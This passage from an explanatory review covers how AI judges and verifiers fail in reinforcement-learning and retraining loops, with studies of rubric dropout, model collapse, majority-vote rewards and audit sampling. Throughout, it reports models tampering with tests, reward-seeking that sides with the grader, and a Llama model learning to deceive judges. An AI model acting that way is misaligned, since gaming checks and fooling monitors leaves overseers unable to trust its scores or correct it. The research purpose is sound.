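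Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice and the software drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops both copies only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, and it improved late scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Neither version corrects the judge, and in the medical run with 50% dropout, there were still 37% of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected.

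Asking the judge a different question can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but to keep false accusations rare, they also had to include targets that had no hidden bad behaviour.

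Another approach is to confine the cheating a model learns rather than try to prevent it. Penalising the cheating that a monitor flags can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct the updates from flagged outputs into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This could remove even cheating that the monitor missed, while keeping what the model learned about its task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

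### Habits that stay in the weights

Training a model to imitate outputs that passed is the safest method when faults are rare, but it can prepare the model to exploit a later reward. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution and the program that tested the solution, so it could pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test.

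The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. They fine-tuned several models on this data and then trained them with GRPO, using the test result as the main reward. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of GRPO, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B soon began to, and both cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Neither learned to cheat when GRPO started from the original model. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after the same fine-tuning.

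In the arithmetic experiments, fine-tuning made an exploitable pattern more frequent at the start. Three smaller models began cheating sooner when a higher share of their 2,000 fine-tuning examples showed cheating. The form of the cheating carried over too. Qwen2.5-7B tampered with the test, as o4-mini sometimes had, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from GRPO alone changed the puzzle's target. Gupta and Joshi note that keeping only the examples that really solved the puzzle removes the inherited habit. This filtering requires a more reliable check than the one that let the cheating through.

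A model may also learn a broader habit of working out what the judge will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. A reward-seeking model might write honest code only because it predicts that the judge would catch cheating, so its outputs would look the same as those of a model that does what its developers intend.

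Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, they reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

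| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than either rate alone, because all the documents discussed honesty and may have made the models more honest overall. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. These were intermediate versions from a run without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

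The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

A reward-seeking model would be hard to correct in a judge-triggered loop. Flagging a bad output might only teach it what the judge objects to in that setting, leaving its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. The model would also follow the judge when the judge was wrong.

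Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety lets it dominate even if it starts out very rare. Working out what the judge rewards can help the model in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

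This hypothesis complicates the case for variety as a remedy. Rubric Dropout varied the reward and reduced the model's exploitation of single criteria. More varied tasks might also suppress narrow tricks, but strengthen the general habit of pleasing the judge. None of these studies measured both effects in the same model.

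## What happens over repeated rounds of retraining

Each round of retraining starts from the model that the last round produced, so an error too small to matter in one round can build up over many. Between rounds, the operator has to choose whether to leave the judge unchanged, retrain it on new outputs, or replace it with the model's own grading.

### Retraining without a filter

A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs tends to get worse and lose variety, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024, and that later experiments found even a small share of synthetic data can do harm.

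A simple case shows how the errors build up. Suppose a model is a single number, its estimate of some quantity. It produces 100 outputs that scatter around this estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and their average becomes the next model's estimate. Each round adds a random error of about 0.1. Later rounds don't correct these errors, so after 100 rounds the typical error has grown to about 1, as large as the scatter of a single output.

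Filtering can prevent this. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that when classifiers learn from randomly mislabelled data, retraining either fails completely or reaches perfect accuracy, with a sharp threshold set by how often the verifier accepts right and wrong labels. When a judge's errors are random, the sign of Youden's index marks a similar threshold. A consistent bias in the judge has a more gradual effect.

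### How a fixed judge pulls the model towards its own belief

Yi and colleagues analyse linear regression, where a model predicts a number from some inputs using a list of coefficients. The judge has its own version of these coefficients, which this section calls its belief. It passes a generated example only if the example is close enough to what its belief predicts. In each round, the current model generates examples, the judge filters them, and those that pass determine the next model's coefficients.

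The filter works because the model's outputs vary, and those closer to the judge's belief pass more often. The average of the outputs that pass therefore lies between the model's current estimate and the judge's belief, and that average becomes the next model's estimate.

In a single round, filtering reduces the random error caused by the model's limited original data, but it adds the judge's bias. The round improves the model if variance falls by more than the squared bias, provided enough examples pass the filter to keep new sampling noise small.

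Over many rounds, the judge's belief determines the result. Let Dₖ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and the judge's belief after k rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that

Dₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏ × D₀ + pσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k − j) − 1) ÷ nⱼ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, p is the number of coefficients, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and nⱼ is the number of passed examples per coefficient in round j. The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks by the same factor every round. The second term is the sampling noise from each round, which later rounds shrink in the same way.

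If the number of passed examples keeps growing, both terms go to zero and the model converges to the judge's belief. If that number stays at n, the second term levels off at pσ²/n × ρ/(1 − ρ²). Without a filter, the noise would grow every round, so even a biased judge prevents runaway collapse. But the bound does not include the true coefficients, and the model reaches them only if the judge's belief is correct.

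### A worked example

Suppose the true value is 0, the judge's estimate is 0.5, and the model starts at −1. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the judge's estimate by 0.6, and there is no sampling noise.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the judge's belief | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
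| 3 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rounds remove almost all the error, but later rounds move the model past the truth and make it worse. The pass rate would not reveal this, because it rises in every round as the model approaches the judge's belief. The operator would have to check the outputs against the truth to know to stop after round 2.

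In the long run, the loop reduces the model's error only if the model starts with a larger error than the judge's. If a model starts at 2, the judge's belief lies between it and the truth. Its error falls from 2 to 1.4 and then 1.04, and levels off at 0.5 without ever rising. A model that starts at 0.2 is already more accurate than the judge, and its error grows from the first round.

According to Yi and colleagues, the judge's selectivity affects how fast the model reaches the limit but not the limit itself, so in this example a stricter filter would bring on the reversal sooner.

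Adding correct data lowers the limit. If 20% of the weight in each round came from examples centred on the true value, the model would settle at about 0.31 instead of 0.5, and at 50% it would settle at about 0.14. Some bias always remains because the judge still selects the rest of the data.

### Evidence from images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first confirmed the theory in simulations of linear regression. Over 60 rounds with a biased judge, the estimates converged to the judge's belief rather than the truth, and they converged faster when the judge was more selective.

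They then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. In each of 40 rounds, a judge scored the generator's images for realism, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. The strongest judge was trained on all 60,000 real images. The researchers measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. The best retrained generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Retraining without a filter made the images much worse.

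The generator itself never trained on the other 59,500 real images, so its improvement came from information in the judge's verdicts. Judges trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Yi and colleagues also suspect that the judge rejected too many images in digit styles that were hard for the generator to draw, which would reduce variety even as the average image improved.

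Their third experiment used a very small language model, SmolLM2-135M. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized news articles from the XSUM dataset and then trained on the best 12.5% of its summaries. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without a filter they stayed near the starting level. The filter ranked summaries by how many words they shared with the reference summaries, and the test used the same measure. The experiment shows that good selection can help for several rounds, but because it had no AI judge, it doesn't test whether a language model would converge to a biased judge's belief.

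The theory also makes assumptions that don't fully apply to language models. It assumes a single set of true coefficients, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single true model of language. It also assumes that the model is trained to imitate data that passes a filter. Reinforcement learning instead optimizes directly for reward and may overshoot a judge's belief in ways the theory can't represent.

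*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions but studies a judge that measures every error exactly. With such a judge, repeated filtering shrinks the model's initial error by a constant factor per round, as long as the judge's tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the outputs. With a loose tolerance, the error can't fall quickly. The results also suggest that some randomness in the outputs is useful, because a filter can't improve a model whose outputs are all alike.

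However, Sheen and Zhou found that tightening the filter's tolerance can first reduce the error and then increase it when training updates only some coefficients and freezes the rest, as some fine-tuning methods do to save compute. Fewer examples pass the tighter filter, and errors in the frozen coefficients still affect which ones pass.

### A fixed judge catches fewer faults in a stronger model

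The convergence result assumes the same judge works equally well in every round. In practice, a better model makes mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

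The comparison covered only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so a difference in the problems doesn't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-72B's miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even with no false alarms, its Youden's index for the stronger model could be at most 0.17.

The researchers examined nearly 100,000 wrong answers to find the cause. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, all of which a judge can spot without solving the problem. Stronger models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

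False alarms arise because judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject right answers when their own are wrong. When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its written verdicts contained a mistake in its own solution. This helps explain why false alarms in these tests were most common on the hardest problems. If an operator moves the retraining loop on to harder problems as the model improves, the judge will wrongly flag more of the right answers.

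Together, these effects make filtering less useful in later rounds. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong at first, and the judge catches 68% of them without raising false alarms. Filtering cuts the share of wrong answers in the training data from 50% to 24%. If the model improves until only 20% of its answers are wrong, but the judge catches just 17% of those, filtering cuts the share only from 20% to 17%. The model is then training on something close to its own unfiltered outputs, which is the setting that leads to model collapse. As wrong answers become rarer, false alarms also make up a larger share of the judge's flags.

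A larger judge may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers from strong models. Both gave small gains of at most about 10 percentage points, and the gap between them narrowed. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger models.

The evidence compares different models, not successive versions of one model. A model trained against a particular judge could become harder for that judge to check even faster than this comparison suggests, because the judge's miss rate can also rise within a single training run as the model learns to exploit it. Zhou and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show how fast detection would decline over repeated retraining.

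### Retraining the judge between rounds

If better models make subtler mistakes, the judge needs training on those mistakes too, which requires a source of correct labels. If the old judge supplies them, the new one learns its predecessor's errors and the loop still converges towards the old judge's verdicts.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a judge and training its opponent. Both start from the same small model. The judge reads a document and a response, and flags any claim in the response that the document doesn't support. The opponent tries to write hallucinated responses that the judge will miss.

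The opponent learns through GRPO. The judge evaluates each response ten times, and the opponent's reward is 1 minus the fraction of evaluations in which the judge detects the hallucination. If the judge never detects it, the reward is 0 instead of 1, because the judge learns nothing from an impossible example. The judge then trains on the opponent's new responses, labelled as hallucinated, and on faithful responses to the same kind of question.

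This could easily go wrong. The simplest way to write a response that the judge won't flag is to write an accurate one, and labelling that as a hallucination would teach the judge to raise false alarms. The system therefore relies on three sources of information outside the judge's own verdicts:

- Human annotators labelled the data that first trained the judge, from a collection called RAGTruth.
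- The opponent earns a reward only if its response lacks the question's known reference answer or passes the next check. The reference answers also help to screen the faithful examples.
- A separate program looks for names of people, places and other entities that appear in neither the question nor the document, which suggests that the response invented something.

The opponent also loses reward for refusals and empty replies, which it had begun to produce once the other checks were in place.

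For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B that reasons before its verdict, performance on RAGTruth improved in each round. F1 combines the first two columns.

| Stage | Hallucinated responses caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 63.1% | 79.6% | 70.1 |
| Round 1 | 69.9% | 77.1% | 72.9 |
| Round 2 | 70.8% | 77.5% | 73.8 |
| Round 3 | 72.4% | 77.2% | 74.3 |

The miss rate fell from about 37% to 28%, mostly in the first round. The final F1 nearly matched GPT-4o's 74.5.

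Updating the opponent was essential. On another benchmark, a judge built on Qwen3-4B improved from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4 over two rounds with an updated opponent. When the researchers kept the opponent fixed and gave the judge the same amount of training, its score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. Repeatedly retraining a judge on examples that are no longer challenging can therefore leave it worse than not retraining it at all.

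The outside checks mattered as much. Without the requirement that a response omit the reference answer or introduce a new name, the opponent stopped hallucinating but still earned high rewards. The researchers inspected ten of its responses by hand and found no hallucinations, compared with nine in ten under the full system. The samples are very small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The one exception under the full system suggests that some wrong labels remain, since a response can omit the reference answer without contradicting the document.

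Yang and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision, meaning that no stronger model supplied explanations or labels. It still depends on questions with known answers, so an operator whose logs contain only open-ended requests would need another source of labels. The researchers also did not use the improved judge to train a model for real users, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge could keep up with a model that was improving at the same time.

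### Letting the model vote on its own answers

For questions with a short final answer, some researchers train models without a separate judge. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a reward based on majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer serves as the reference. Each response that matches it earns 1, and the others earn 0. The software samples 64 responses for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

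This can work because right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but they warn that the model's earlier training data may have included those problems.

The rewards can be mostly right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 41 and the model's eight answers are 35, 35, 37, 38, 40, 44, 47 and 52. The answer 35 wins the vote, so both responses of 35 wrongly earn 1. The other six are also wrong and correctly earn 0, so six of the eight rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi report that early in one of the TTRL runs, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

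That high figure overstates how safe the method is. In the example, GRPO gives each answer of 35 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other answers −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to answer 35. If six of the eight answers are 35 after more training, six of the eight rewards are wrong. As the answers become more alike, the accuracy of the rewards falls towards the accuracy of the votes.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the right answer may be the most likely one but lose by chance in a small sample. More votes fix only the second problem. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time, a five-vote majority is wrong in 32% of cases and a 65-vote majority in about 5%. If the probabilities are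 reversed, increasing the votes from 5 to 65 raises the chance of a wrong label from 68% to about 95%.

### Why self-judging collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rewards mainly strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Suppose training includes a penalty with weight β for drifting from the previous round's model. If each round reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β set to 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. If the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right.

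The same is true of rewards based on the model's confidence. One of these, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from being equal, so it rewards responses in which the model strongly favours particular words. Such rewards generally help if the model tends to be confident when it is right, and do harm if it is confidently wrong.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of responses per problem. These settings affected when the decline began, but even the most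 stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

How the model failed depended on the reward. Majority voting and self-certainty led to a gradual decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

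Training the model on one problem at a time changed its preferred answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on three of 25 problems. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it initially preferred.

This doesn't fully explain the collapse. If the model only settled on its original majority answers, its accuracy should level off near the accuracy of those votes. Instead, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, the share of correct rewards fell below 1% in seven models after 14 to 195 steps. Right answers that once held the majority must have lost it, contrary to the theory's assumption. A likely reason is that training on one problem changes the answers to others.

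The results with small datasets support that explanation. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The smaller sets changed the model much less overall. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, the model still improved on other problems. Voting may therefore be safe for brief adaptation to a few dozen questions, but a loop that keeps drawing new questions from its users is more like training on a large dataset.

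Average accuracy can hide the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when right answers lose their majority. Gupta and Joshi report that their three models together lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, yet average accuracy on a single attempt did not fall. Their proposed remedy does not require true answers. For each problem, it tracks the share of responses that match the majority and how often the majority answer has recently changed.

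A model can also grade itself by checking its answers one at a time. He et al. tested this on Countdown, the number puzzle that Khalifa et al. adapted for their cheating experiments. Solutions can be hard to find, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200 and then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that was good at following instructions went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to over 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two prompts tried for the checking step. Countdown suits this approach unusually well, unlike the olympiad problems on which similar models caught only about a tenth of their own mistakes.

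### What a few outside checks recover

Self-judging improves considerably when a trusted check settles some of the cases. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a candidate answer by vote, then tries to prove it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This takes one proof attempt for each group of eight responses. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward.

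The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge. The training problems were all mathematical.

| Model | Before training | True answers | Majority vote | AI judge | Vote and Lean check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |

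Majority voting alone achieved most of the improvement that true answers gave, and the Lean check made up the rest.

When a proof attempt fails, the majority answer may still be right, but the system gives it almost no reward and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose four responses say 35, two say 41, one says 38 and one says 40, and the proof of 35 fails. GRPO then gives each 41 an advantage of about +1.5 and the 38 and 40 about −1.4, and barely changes the probability of 35. This helps if 41 is right, but if 35 was right and too hard to prove, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

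Giving no reward at all after a failed proof scored 1.3 points lower on average than this rule. Another variant rewarded the majority answer whether its proof succeeded or failed, which is what ordinary majority voting does, yet it scored between 0.4 and 7.3 points lower than ordinary majority voting. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse, but both methods reward unproved answers. Either the runs differed in some other way, or two runs with the same reward can end up more than 7 points apart. Either way, small differences in the table deserve little weight.

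The Lean check also made errors. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge. It also rejected 12% of right answers, while the AI judge rejected about 4%. Most of its errors came from translating the problem into formal language, and the check still accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

Operators can also pay for correct answers to some of the questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable the model's own labels are, use that estimate to choose a small set of problems for labelling, and use majority answers for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose them, but not when the same number were chosen at random. In a random sample, many of the labels go to questions where the majority answer was already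 correct.

Even an inaccurate outside check can help if it only changes how much each vote counts. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a tool-based verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

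## Auditing the judge and stopping a bad run

An operator needs outside checks on the judge, whether it is a separate model or the model being trained. The judge's error rates change as the trained model changes, and the scores it gives can keep rising while that model gets worse.

### What to measure

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for researchers, most of which also works as a checklist for operators. Its core steps are to measure m and a on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of the run, and to track a trusted check's score alongside the training reward. The table lists these measurements and others from the protocol that matter in a judge-triggered loop.

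| What to record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| m and a on the model's own outputs, at the start and end | The judge has become less accurate as the model changed |
| Trusted score beside the training reward | The model is exploiting the judge |
| Problems solved at least once in several attempts, beside single-attempt accuracy | The model has stopped producing some right answers |
| Results for each topic and each problem | A steady average hides losses |
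| The judge's verdicts on deliberately misleading answers | The judge has weaknesses that ordinary outputs don't trigger |
| The judge's version and settings | A change in settings has altered the verdicts |
| Final and best versions from several runs | One good result was luck |

Gupta and Joshi also advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, as a sign of a healthy run. They recommend comparison runs with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, because either kind of reward can raise scores on an old benchmark.

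The miss rate takes the most work to measure. To estimate a miss rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, an operator needs about 380 outputs known to be bad. At a 2% fault rate, a random sample would need about 19,000 outputs to contain that many. Inserting known faults would take less work but could make the miss rate look too low.

Some audits help before training starts. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment with incomplete programming tests, checking 16 sampled programs per task predicted which tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs.

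### Sampling the outputs that passed

Every missed fault is in the passed set, so reviewing only flagged outputs leads to verification bias. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that labels from the flagged set alone can't put any useful limit on the number of missed faults. Two loops could have the same flagged outputs and labels even if one's passed set is clean and the other's is full of faults. The proof is about filters that choose documents for human review, but a judge that decides which outputs reach reviewers does the same job.

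To audit the passed set, the operator fixes a sample size n, draws n passed outputs at random from the current model and sends them all to the trusted check. If a share U of the passed outputs is bad, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on U when the sample is clean:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a sample of 300 passed outputs contains no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that under 1% of all passed outputs are bad. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 with no bad outputs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact number as 2,995.

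A judge can meet the 0.1% limit and still fail this audit. If the true share of bad outputs is 0.05%, a sample of 2,995 has a 78% chance of containing at least one. Allowing one bad output raises the required sample to about 4,740. The operator has to choose the sample size beforehand, because extending the sample after finding a bad output, or stopping early because none has appeared, invalidates the 95% figure unless the statistical method allows for it.

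The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but eight answers to the same question often share a fault. If they always did, 3,000 outputs from 375 questions would provide only as much evidence as 375 independent outputs, and finding no bad outputs in the sample would show only that under 0.8% are bad.

When faults are rare, a judge can have a high miss rate even if nearly all the outputs it passes are good. Suppose the judge catches 45 faults in a batch of 10,000 outputs and passes about 9,450. If an audit finds that less than 0.1% of the passed outputs are faulty, the judge could still have missed nine of 54 faults, a miss rate of 17%.

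A better sampling plan can't avoid most of this labeling. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* proves that the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the passed set divided by the number of missed faults to be ruled out. For the 9,330 passed outputs in the earlier example, a sample of about 275 with no faults would rule out 100 or more missed faults. Ruling out 10 or more would take a faultless sample of about 2,400.

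Random samples measure how common faults are, but they are a slow way to find rare ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a targeted test triggers harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Passing one such test is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean replies to ordinary test prompts would be that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The targeted test is useful because it succeeds much more often on unsafe models, and an attack that succeeded on 90% of both kinds would provide no evidence.

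### How many human labels a judge can save

An operator could try to save on human labels with a method such as PPI++, which adds the judge's verdicts on many outputs to a few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any unbiased method of this kind can save. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels:

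greatest possible saving factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 500 labels are as informative as 1,000 would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, however many verdicts the operator collects. (They assume that the verdicts are right at least half the time.)

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still be subject to this limit. If a model is right 98% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the correct labels 98% of the time but provides no information. The example judge, with an m of 10% and an a of 5%, is much better. But at a 2% fault rate its verdicts are right only 94.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the model's outputs, so the limit applies. Its saving factor is about 1.3, so the operator would still need about 770 labels to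 do the work of 1,000.

Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were often well below the limit. They tested yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering, which may be the case when the judge has a reference answer. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 8. The theorem applies only to estimating an average score, so a judge that saves few labels can still help people find individual faults.

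### Adding more judges

Several judges should be more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

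The models often made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had made independent errors at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. An operator needs correct labels to find the best judge, but building a labelled test is still a better use of resources than adding judges.

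When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of those errors may be debatable, since many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies, and a panel with the best judge from each developer was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The exception was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another. Kohli tested only classification and choices between two answers, so judges' errors on long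 answers may overlap more or less.

### Using a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges prevent exploitation. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the trusted check and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained three models with GRPO, using one judge per run.

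With judges that didn't reason before scoring, the judge's score rose but the trusted score eventually fell. This familiar failure occurred with judges of every size, though later with larger ones. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose, and the trusted score climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what users asked. The same outputs deceived gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them. The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the Llama model's creative writing to the baseline model's about 90% of the time. That placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. The other two trained models scored lower there.

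The judges' measured accuracy did not predict which of them would lead to high trusted scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two reasoning judges scored 85.9, yet only the reasoning judge led to high trusted scores.

Reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. A trusted check that helped to train the judge may therefore share its weaknesses. But an independent check can also fail, as GPT-4.1 did despite having no part in the training. An operator who uses a model as the trusted check still needs people to read some of the highest-scoring outputs.

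Fine-tuning a judge on text that has fooled it offers partial protection. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the average number of missed faults during GRPO fell from 655 to 42 with a fine-tuned judge, and the eight collapses that missed faults had caused no longer occurred. But a new search found other text that the fine-tuned judges wrongly passed 9% to 31% of the time.

### How quickly models exploit a planted bias

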